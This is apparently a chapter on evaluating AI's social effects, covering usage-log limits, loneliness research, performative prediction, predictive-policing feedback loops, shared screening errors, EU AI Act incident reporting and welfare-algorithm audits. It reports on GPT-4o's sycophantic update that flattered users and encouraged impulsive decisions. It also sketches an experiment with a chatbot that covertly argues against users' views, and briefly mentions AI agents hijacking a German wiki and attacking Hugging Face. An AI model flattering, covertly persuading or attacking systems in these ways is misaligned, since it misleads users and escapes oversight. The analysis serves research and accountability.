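In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) tracks use hour by hour. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Personal use rises from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends.

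These figures describe use in detail, but they cover only the conversations themselves. The logs record that someone wanted help sleeping, but not whether she slept, whether the tax returns were correct, or what the same person asked a different chatbot. They also contain only Y₁, what people do with Claude, and not what they would have done without it. For example, they don't show that someone who asked Claude about a tax form would otherwise have asked her sister.

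Anthropic tried to fill part of this gap with a survey that linked the answers of about 9,700 users to a sample of up to 20 sessions each. Sixty-eight percent said they learned more with AI, and the people who most often handed over whole tasks said so at about the same rate as everyone else. This is mildly reassuring about lost skills, but Anthropic accepts that people can lose skills while reporting that they are learning. The developers in METR's study misjudged even their own speed. The survey sample was also unusual. About 30 percent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and only 12 percent of respondents were women.

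Logs are also a poor way to count harms. If an analyst asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. Descriptions of groups of conversations also tend to exaggerate, and may call ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to use these descriptions to estimate how common a harm is, and to sort conversations into fixed categories instead, with an option for "nothing notable". The 94 percent accuracy figure doesn't show that counts of harms are accurate, because Tamkin and colleagues measured it for topics and did not test judgements about users' emotions or Claude's behaviour.

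Rare events are hard to measure even with good categories. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01 percent of American conversations. Even if the whole sample were American, that would be only about 25 conversations. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in a thousand would add about 250 false cases, ten times as many as the real ones. A person could remove the false cases by reading the flagged conversations, but the tool is designed to avoid having people read them.

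### Surveys of lonely users

Researchers have to study users to learn about their lives. Suppose the tenant who talks to a chatbot at night is lonely. She may have turned to it because she was lonely, or she may have become lonelier because she talks to it instead of phoning her friend. A recent move to a new city could also explain both her loneliness and her chatbot use.

A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Thirty-three percent said they had an AI companion, and about 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least 26 percent of respondents had both. A lack of close friends therefore doesn't explain why most of these young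 people use an AI companion, although they may still be lonely.

Following the same people over time gives somewhat better evidence. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a review published by an app maker, more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. Loneliness and chatbot use could therefore reinforce each other.

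The researchers also tracked major life events, which addresses some of the other explanations. But an event they didn't record, such as a quarrel with a close friend, could still have increased both loneliness and chatbot use. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) covered the study under a headline claiming that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier", which this kind of study can't show. Moen also describes short experiments in which a session with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. These results could both be right, because a chatbot may reduce loneliness for an evening without reducing it over a year.

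### Trials with and without a chatbot

Random assignment removes self-selection bias from studies of chatbot use, but only for the factors that researchers randomise. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, by Phang and colleagues, describes a 28-day trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with nearly 1,000 people in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text or voice and to have particular kinds of conversations. The effect of voice on wellbeing varied with participants' initial emotional state and how long they used it.

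The trial's best-known finding is that very heavy users showed more signs of emotional dependence. However, participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so this is an association, like Gallup's, even though the trial was randomised. The trial also couldn't show how participants would have felt without ChatGPT, because all of them used it.

Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The group that stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the other group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). Its members also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02).

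Of these people, 84.4 percent said they used AI most often for productivity, so most were not looking for company from a chatbot. While they were without AI, they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to it. An assessment limited to emotional conversations would have missed this effect, as would one based on logs.

The result is not strong enough to settle the question. With a p-value of 0.03, it could still be due to chance, and participants knew which group they were in, so some may have made a special effort to see friends. The trial also measured only what happens when regular users stop for two weeks. Someone who has never used a chatbot might not become lonelier by starting, and someone who gave it up for a year might replace it with television.

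### Testing for gradual persuasion

A chatbot might also change people's opinions so gradually that they don't notice. Testing this takes longer, and the researchers have to hide the purpose from participants until the end. They could randomly assign volunteers to one of three groups for two months. The first group uses an ordinary chatbot. The second uses one that covertly argues against the user's view of a certain economic policy whenever it comes up. The third uses the ordinary chatbot but also has a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argues against the user's view of that policy. Surveys before and after would measure how far opinions moved in each group.

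The covert chatbot might have little effect simply because it had few chances to argue. In Anthropic's analysis, about 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who had 100 conversations in two months would raise such subjects in about six of them, and one particular policy in fewer. The researchers would need to record how often the policy came up to tell whether the covert arguments were weak or the participants had hardly seen any.

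A small effect in such an experiment would be evidence that a slight slant in everyday answers does not quickly transform people's politics. It would be weaker evidence about a chatbot that steers conversations towards a subject or that people use for years. Even a small shift could matter in a close vote if a widely used chatbot pushed everyone the same way. If the chatbot argued against each person's view, as in this design, some of the shifts would cancel out and the effect on the vote would be smaller.

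### Who evaluates which social effects

Developers usually publish a report when they release a new model, and outside researchers then test the model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 release reports and 248 sources published after release, of which 211 came entirely from third parties. It scored the detail on each of seven social effects from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand and interpret the result).

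| Social effect | Evidence that would help | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | Harmful associations in outputs | Outsiders or the developer |
| Sensitive content | Hate speech or offensive images in outputs | Outsiders or the developer |
| Unequal performance | Error rates for different groups | Outsiders or the developer |
| Privacy | Whether the model reveals personal data from its training | Outsiders in part, but reliable methods are scarce |
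| Environmental costs | Computing power used, energy, location of data centres | Mainly the developer |
| Financial costs | Spending on training and running the model | Mainly the developer |
| Data and moderation labour | Number of workers, their countries, pay and conditions | Mainly the developer |

Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how Reuel and colleagues found their sources. They scored developers' reports even when these contained nothing on a subject, but they found third-party evaluations by searching for that subject. The scores also measure detail, not quality, so a thorough account of a bad test could get a 3. Still, the developers' reports gave little detail. Among 16 developers the researchers compared, Google had the highest average, at 1.30.

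Outsiders can't easily make up for this in the last three rows of the table. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (about 8 percent) had anything on the people who label data and moderate content, and third parties published almost nothing on them either. Researchers can test a chatbot for stereotypes by prompting it, but they can't learn that way what a worker in another country earned for labelling its training data.

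Developers don't always have the facts themselves. One interviewee said that some companies that rent out computing power won't give the postcode of their data centre, which makes it hard to work out the environmental impact. But the decline in environmental reporting suggests that developers' unwillingness to report is the bigger obstacle. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The quarters had only 4 and 11 models respectively, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines between successive models from the same developer. Another interviewee, from a commercial developer, called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies would rather report nothing than look bad.

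The study covers models before anyone deploys them for a particular use. It deliberately leaves out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality, because these depend on how people use a model. So a developer could score 3 on all seven effects even if no one had checked whether its chatbot makes users lonelier.

### How outsiders get data on users

Real conversations are easiest to study with the provider's help. In spring 2026, Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies and run them through Anthropic Insights, each on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic kept the right to review the work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that could help people misuse Claude, but the groups could publish unfavourable findings. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says the company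 believes this was the first public project of its kind.

The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, those that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. However, the researchers couldn't open a conversation to check whether it had been labelled correctly. They had tried out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but its users tend to make casual and creative requests, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories.

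The arrangement also depends on Anthropic's goodwill. The company paid for the analysis and chose groups it already knew. It excluded business customers' data, so outsiders could not have used the arrangement to learn how a business's staff use Claude.

Researchers can instead ask users to donate their conversations. WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share what they typed. Researchers can also ask people to download and share their chat history, then interview them about their lives outside the chats. They can then connect a conversation with what happened to the person afterwards, which is rarely possible with a provider's logs. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) describes a Stanford study that analysed conversations from more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service for designing and talking to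 virtual characters. People with few social ties who used it to make virtual friends tended to have poor wellbeing.

Donated data is biased because people who are ashamed of their conversations are less likely to share them. The conversations may also contain details about friends or relatives who never agreed to take part.

European law gives researchers stronger rights to data, but mainly for social media. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data, including non-public data, from very large online platforms and search engines. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. Researchers apply through a national regulator, must be independent of commercial interests, and must need the data to study a systemic risk, such as a threat to elections or mental health.

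The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit that definition well. Researchers have the clearest case for access when a chatbot replies in public on a large social network, as xAI's Grok does on X. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine, and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025. But even if the Commission designates a chatbot's search feature, researchers may not get access to conversations that involve no search. To study a conversation like the tenant's, they will probably still need her cooperation or the provider's.

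## Consequences that assessments do not anticipate

Even with every conversation in front of her, an assessor can look only for effects that she has thought of. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why purposeful action so often has results that nobody planned. His paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, gives five reasons, all of which could apply to the rent office:

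- People lack the relevant facts, and sometimes could not have got them in time. The office can't know how applicants will react to a tool that no city has used before.
- They make a mistake, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. A tool that sorted parking permits well may do badly with rent grants.
- They want one result so much that they don't consider the others. A manager with orders to cut fraud may never ask about delays.
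- Their values commit them to acting whatever the consequences. An official who believes that the city must never pay a false claim won't ask what the checks cost honest tenants.
- They make a public prediction that changes what people do. Merton's example was Karl Marx's forecast that workers would grow poorer. It encouraged workers to form unions, which slowed the trend Marx had forecast.

Merton also warned against assuming that unanticipated consequences are bad. For instance, the fraud checks might reveal tenants who are entitled to larger grants.

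An effect is impossible for an assessor to foresee only when the facts needed to predict it are missing. In all other cases somebody could have foreseen the effect, and often somebody did. For example, if each of the tool's 770 flags takes an hour to check and the office planned for only 300 hours, any officer could have predicted the backlog before launch.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) quotes Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, as saying that some of the harm to chatbot users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, she tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some of her colleagues argued at the time that adults should be free to use such products as they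 liked.

Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were, because large organisations receive many warnings and most of the feared harms never happen. A dated memo or test result is therefore better evidence than a recollection. It still matters whether staff predicted an effect, because that affects what the organisation needs to do next. More research might reveal an effect that nobody knew about, but if staff had already predicted it, the organisation needs to give their warnings more weight in its decisions.

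### Predictions that change behaviour

Suppose a cruder version of the rent tool flags every application without a letter from the landlord. The vendor tests it on 10,000 past applications, 300 of them fraudulent. After the office starts using it, fraudsters work out the rule, and most of them forge a letter.

| | Past applications | After fraudsters adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applications with no letter, out of 300 | 240 | 40 |
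| Honest applications with no letter, out of 9,700 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of fraud that the tool flags | 80% | 13% |
| Share of flags that are fraudulent | 19% | 4% |

The vendor's figure of 80 percent was correct only for conditions without the tool. The honest tenants whose landlords won't write letters are no better off, and they now receive nearly all the flags.

Juan Perdomo, who also led the study of Wisconsin schools, and three colleagues gave this problem a mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). The usual measure of a model's error, known as its risk, is

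Risk(θ) = average of ℓ(θ; z), for cases z drawn from D

Here θ stands for the model's settings, z is one case together with its outcome, ℓ is the size of the model's error on that case, and D is the population of cases. The formula treats D as fixed. Performative risk replaces it with D(θ), the population that exists once people are using the model with settings θ:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(θ; z), for cases z drawn from D(θ)

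A model's performative risk is its average error on the cases that arise after its release. An assessor can estimate this risk without knowing the model's parameters θ by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes observed after release.

The idea covers more than fraud. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, includes cases in which people change as little as possible about themselves to get a different result, as an honest tenant might by finding a missing letter. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), the effect is common whenever a prediction concerns people, and sometimes it is the whole purpose of the prediction, as when doctors want to know who is likely to fall ill so that they can prevent the illness.

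Developers usually respond to such changes by retraining the model on new data, which can make it accurate without making it harmless. Suppose landlords buy a tool that predicts a tenant's chance of missing a payment, and charge riskier tenants a larger deposit. Without the tool, 5 percent of tenants would miss a payment. The deposits leave tenants with less money, so the actual rate becomes 5 percent plus half the rate the tool predicts.

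The first version of the tool predicts that 5 percent of people will miss a payment, and 7.5 percent do. After retraining, it predicts 7.5 percent, and the rate rises to 8.75. With further retraining, the prediction and the actual rate both settle at 10 percent. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it helped to produce would leave it unchanged. An accuracy check at that point would show no error, even though the tool has doubled the number of missed payments.

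*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable model can be far from the best one even by the standard of performative risk. In the landlord example, suppose a missed payment counts as 1, a full record counts as 0, and the error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The stable model's average error is 0.09. A model that predicts zero risk for everyone averages 0.05, because landlords then charge no extra deposits and fewer tenants miss a payment. Retraining would move away from that model, so Miller and colleagues developed methods that minimise performative risk directly.

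Performative risk still measures the model's errors, not the harm to tenants. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the 2020 framework can't express the effect of deployment because it leaves out the case in which nobody deploys the model. In the landlord example, that effect is 5 percentage points, and an assessor can find it only by comparing how tenants fare with and without the tool.

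### Records that the system shapes

A system can also distort the evidence about itself even when nobody changes their behaviour, because organisations record only what they look for. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Danielle Ensign and colleagues, 2018) uses a mathematical model to show how this happens when police send patrols to places with more recorded crime.

A simplified version has two districts, North and South. Each has 100 crimes a month that a patrol could discover, and each patrol discovers 5 of them. The police have ten patrols. Because of past habits, the records start with 60 crimes in North and 40 in South.

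| | Crimes recorded in North | Crimes recorded in South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After a year, with patrols in proportion to the records | 420 | 280 | 60% |
| After a year, with eight patrols in the district with more records | 540 | 160 | 77% |
| After a year, with all ten patrols there | 660 | 40 | 94% |

Sending patrols to districts in proportion to their recorded crime preserves the false difference between them indefinitely, and concentrating patrols where recorded crime is highest makes it larger. In either case, the new records appear to confirm the predictions. This can happen even if the districts start out equal, because a few chance discoveries in the first month can draw more patrols to one of them.

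An assessor can detect the problem without seeing the model if she knows where the patrols went. With eight patrols in North and two in South, the police discover 40 crimes a month in North and 10 in South, which is 5 per patrol in each district. Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction based on the same idea, which adjusts the data going into the model but not the model itself. It can't help with a district that gets no patrols, since there is no data to adjust. Crimes that residents report provide a separate check, but people in some districts may be less willing to call the police.

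The example assumes that patrols discover crimes without preventing any. It also applies best to offences such as drug possession, which the police mostly learn about by looking for them. Murders are usually recorded no matter where the police patrol.

The rent office would create the same loop if it investigated only flagged applications and retrained the tool on the fraud it found. The South American child-welfare model could also create one if alerts lead to more agency contact and a relative's contact with the agency then raises a child's score. In letting deployers use sensitive data to look for bias, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs.

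### Errors that many organisations share

Suppose a tenant applies to five landlords, each of whom uses screening software that wrongly rejects 10 percent of reliable tenants. If the landlords use five unrelated tools, the chance that all five wrongly reject her is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they use the same tool and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 1 in 10. For 100,000 reliable tenants, the results are:

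| Landlords that wrongly reject the tenant | Five unrelated tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| One | 32,805 | 0 |
| Two to four | 8,145 | 0 |
| All five | 1 | 10,000 |

Both columns contain 50,000 wrong rejections, and an audit of any single landlord would find the same 10 percent error rate. The shared tool wrongly rejects fewer people, and one correction would help all of them. But it leaves 10,000 reliable tenants with nowhere to live, compared with one for the unrelated tools.

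The tools don't have to be identical. They might all rely on the same credit file for some tenants. If s is the share of tenants about whom all the tools agree for such a reason, e is the error rate and n is the number of landlords, the chance that every landlord wrongly rejects a reliable tenant is

s × e + (1 − s) × eⁿ

With s at 20 percent, about 2,000 of the 100,000 tenants would be shut out everywhere. Most of the danger therefore comes from the overlap, and a market with five vendors may offer less protection than it appears to.

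No landlord's records would show that all five screening tools reject the same applicant, because each landlord sees only its own decision. An assessor could submit the same invented tenants to all five tools and count how many every tool rejects. If the count is far above what independent errors would produce, the tools' errors probably have a common cause.

### The GPT-4o update

Through ChatGPT, one company's errors can reach even more people. In April 2025 about 500 million people used it each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and most got the same default model, GPT-4o. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI gave them an updated version that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

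The company had checked the update in several ways. The table draws on OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and on Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times.

| Check before release | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | No release test for sycophancy |
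| Safety tests | Among the best of the candidate versions | Mostly about malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users, known as an A/B test | Users preferred it and returned more often | Didn't measure whether the answers were good for them |
| Conversations with expert staff | Some thought it felt "slightly off" | Sycophancy was not an explicit item to check |

OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The company had also used such ratings to judge the A/B test. Users who enjoy flattery reward it in training and then approve of it in the test, so the test was a poor way to detect it.

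Managers chose good numbers over the unease of a few experts, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. The company wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. If they are right, OpenAI had predicted the problem but not measured it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

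Users complained at once. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the update was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The response was fast, but the restored version, from March, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. A less flattering default model, GPT-5, arrived in August.

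OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good, and to announce small updates. It also planned an early trial for volunteers. Letting experts' concerns block a release responds most directly to the mistake, but it depends on managers continuing to accept slower growth. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

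Nobody knows how much harm the April update did. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases cover a much longer period than the update's four days, and reporters can't tell how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

### Staged release

Organisations have five common replies to surprises of this kind. The table shows how well each could catch the three mechanisms.

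| Reply | Changed behaviour | Distorted records | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Quick reactions only | Rarely | Rarely |
| Monitoring with thresholds | Yes, with random checks | Yes, with random checks | Only if organisations pool data |
| Incident reports | Sudden, visible harm | Rarely | Yes, if one body gets all the reports |
| Reassessment after a change | If the change is in the system | If the assessor gets new data | If the assessor looks beyond one organisation |
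| Expiry dates | Slow reactions too | If the assessor gets new data | If the assessor looks beyond one organisation |

In a staged release, a few people get the system first, and others get it only if nothing goes wrong. The Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), calls for chatbots' effects on mental health to be assessed this way, in cautious stages like those of a clinical trial. OpenAI's release took two days. Given how fast the complaints came, a week at each stage would probably have exposed the flattery before it reached everyone.

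However, the A/B test was itself a small first stage, and it made the update look better. A stage is useful only if someone measures the right thing, and it must include many users to detect rare harms. In a later sample, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. By the rule of thumb for trials, detecting a rise from 0.07 to 0.10 percent would take about 150,000 users in each group. OpenAI could easily have included that many, but it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

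Some effects appear only at full scale. Fraudsters have little reason to study a tool that one district in ten uses, and a tenant whom one landlord wrongly rejects can still apply to four others. In both cases, a pilot could go perfectly and still fail to predict the effects of full deployment.

### Monitoring with set thresholds

Monitoring continues after everyone has the system. The office should decide before launch what it will measure, what result would be unacceptable, and who must then do what. If it waits until it has the results, managers who like the tool can explain away the bad ones.

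What the office measures matters more than how often it measures. With the cruder rent tool, the fraud the office catches would fall from 240 cases to 40, while fraud among the applications the tool did not flag would rise from 60 in 8,760 to 260 in 8,960, or from 0.7 to 2.9 percent. If the office counted only the fraud it caught, it could easily conclude that the tool had scared fraudsters off. To detect the rise, it has to investigate some of the applications that the tool did not flag.

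Suppose the office investigates 400 unflagged applications at random each month, and has agreed to suspend the tool if it finds 8 or more frauds. It would expect to find about 3 a month before fraudsters adapt and about 12 afterwards. With this threshold, the office would detect the change in the first month about nine times in ten, and would have a false alarm in about one month in a hundred. The random sample would also break the feedback loop, because it would include fraud that the tool misses.

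Random checks cost money and inconvenience honest people, so the office should make them quick and pay the grants in the meantime. Random checks also find only what the investigators examine. OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, so it did not see how many users were in distress. More recently, AI agents took over a German wiki, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers discovered the takeover, not OpenAI's monitoring or the regulator's.

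The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan. The 2026 regulation dropped a proposed compulsory template for these plans, and the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This lets a provider fit the plan to its system but may make plans harder to compare.

### Incident reports

People file incident reports when they notice that something has gone wrong. They don't need to know in advance what to look for, so incident reports are the best of the five replies for complete surprises. The complaints about GPT-4o worked this way, although users posted them in public instead of filling in a form. A central body that gets reports from many organisations can also spot an error that looks like bad luck to each organisation alone.

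The method fails when victims can't see the harm or can't connect it to the system. A tenant who gets five rejections doesn't know that one tool produced them all. A resident of North sees more patrols but not the records used to send them there. The underpaid claimants in Canada's Employment Insurance case had no reason to ask about a payment that looked normal.

Even a person who knows about the system may be unable to tell whether it harmed her. Suppose, as before, that 5 percent of flagged applicants would lose their homes anyway and that the flag raises this to 15 percent. Of the 770 people the tool flags, about 116 lose their homes, 77 of them because of the flag. Nothing in a person's file shows whether she is among the 77. An investigator would need a comparison group to find the harm even if all 116 filed reports, and a lack of reports would not show that the flag had caused no evictions.

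Reporting rules also tend to focus on dramatic events. Raman and colleagues observe that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI prioritises serious incidents over the combined effect of many biased outputs. Slightly worse advice for millions of people could do more damage than a single major failure and still not produce a reportable incident.

### The EU's serious-incident duty

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national regulator. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Indirect causes count, so the vendor might still have to report the eviction even though an officer made a decision between the score and the eviction. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) gives deadlines of 2 to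 15 days, depending on the incident's severity and type.

As of December 2026, providers do not yet have to comply with the reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives the starting date as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission had earlier announced August 2026. The 2026 regulation postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and the duty depends on those rules, although the regulation does not name Article 73 itself among the provisions it postpones. The Commission's guidance on reporting, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) dates to 26 September 2025, is still a draft.

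The Act's rules apply to a high-risk system already in use on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities and their suppliers must still comply by 2 August 2030, even without such a change. If the rent office were in the EU and launched its tool before December 2027, the vendor might have no duty to report incidents until 2030.

A separate duty in Article 55 already covers the most powerful general-purpose models. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required reports about general-purpose AI. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that under the EU's arrangements, a provider sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident and a final report within 60 days after that. The provider may group similar incidents, which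 could help regulators notice a shared cause.

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face but may not require companies to report future incidents. One reason, according to The Next Web, is that Article 55 applies once a provider puts a model on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the attack was an internal one it had never released.

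According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where the EU was affected and what they changed. Its need to ask for the number suggests that the reports alone had not given it complete information.

### Reassessment and expiry dates

An organisation can also repeat its assessment whenever the system changes. Canadian departments must do this, and so must deployers under Article 27 of the EU AI Act once that article applies. Uuk reports that the Commission published a draft template for the Article 27 assessment in November 2026 and will take comments until 15 January 2027.

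Deciding which changes require a reassessment is hard. OpenAI expected its April update to be fairly subtle, and concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a small launch. Small changes can also add up. Suppose the rent office reassesses the tool only if an update changes the share of applications it flags by at least one percentage point. Ten updates that each add 0.3 points would raise the share from 7.7 to 10.7 percent without triggering a reassessment. The office should compare each new version with the last one it assessed, not with the version just before it.

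A rule of this kind also doesn't cover changes outside the system. The tool may stay the same while fraudsters learn to forge letters, two officers leave the team, and a local charity starts using the same scores to decide whom to help. An expiry date covers these cases because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change. The office's permission to use the tool would lapse after, say, 12 months, and managers who want to keep using the tool would have to produce new evidence.

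An expiry date does not prevent harm that happens between renewals. The GPT-4o update, for example, lasted only four days. Renewal can also become a formality, especially if the office relies on records that the tool has shaped or can no longer process applications without it. To prevent this, the office could run a trial with the tool's flags hidden in the last two months before each renewal, then follow the applicants for six months. The city would have to set the expiry date late enough for the eviction figures to arrive, and keep enough trained officers to process applications if it doesn't renew the tool.

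## What happens to the findings

Suppose the rent office runs that trial and finds that the flags cause 77 evictions for every 10,000 applications. The evaluator sends her report to the manager who hired her. He could raise the cut-off or assign more officers to the backlog. The vendor could change the model and the city council could cancel the contract, but only if somebody shows them the report.

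*Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition of accountability that fits this problem. An actor reports on a system's effects to a forum, which judges the report and can demand changes. Accountability also requires criteria for the judgement and consequences that follow from it. If the manager who runs the tool is the only person to read the report, there is no forum, however good the evaluation was.

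### The unreleased child-welfare audit

Eticas had unusually broad access to data when it audited the South American child-welfare model, because the international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020. The institutions that commissioned it did not have to publish it, and they never did.

Some of the recommendations would have taken little effort, such as telling every user that the model predicts separation from the family. Others required work on the model. For example, substance abuse by the mother appeared in only 0.3 percent of the training data but counted heavily in the score. The auditors wanted the developers to remove such rare signals from the model and handle them with explicit rules. They also wanted the ministry to record which children were indigenous or migrants, solely to check how the model scored them.

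Galdon Clavell and Magaard can't say whether the ministry did any of this. They assume the system is still scoring children. Confidentiality obligations kept the country's name out of the summary they published six years later, so a parent there can't tell that the findings concern her own child, and a legislator can't question the minister about them.

Eticas also audited a national system for matching job seekers to vacancies, using records of more than 25,000 people, and that report never came out either. There can be good reasons for confidentiality. A ministry may let auditors see sensitive records only if it controls what they publish, and a public audit based on poor data might be less useful than a private one based on good data. But a contract could protect the records and still allow the conclusions to be published. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit of the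 Brazilian hospital system Robot Laura, and the full report is public, including its unfavourable findings.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that publication, more than regulation, turns an audit into accountability, but one of their own examples complicates this. Two civil-society organisations challenged Buenos Aires' facial recognition system in court, which led to the technical examinations of 2022 and then to a ruling that the system was unconstitutional. The court could compel access and impose a decision. Publication probably matters most when nobody who receives the findings has those powers.

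### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, an official who had the power to stop a system did so after receiving bad results about it. The city released the code and test results to journalists, who describe the case in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

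Amsterdam's caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. It was supposed to flag fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it flagged, and save €2.4 million a year.

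The developers chose a type of model whose predictions people can follow and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about the applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age.

The city measured fairness by the false positive share, the percentage of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The table compares the measure with three alternatives, using Lighthouse's figures for the original model.

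| Measure | What it is a share of | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: wrong flags | All applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrong flags | Applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrong flags | Flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

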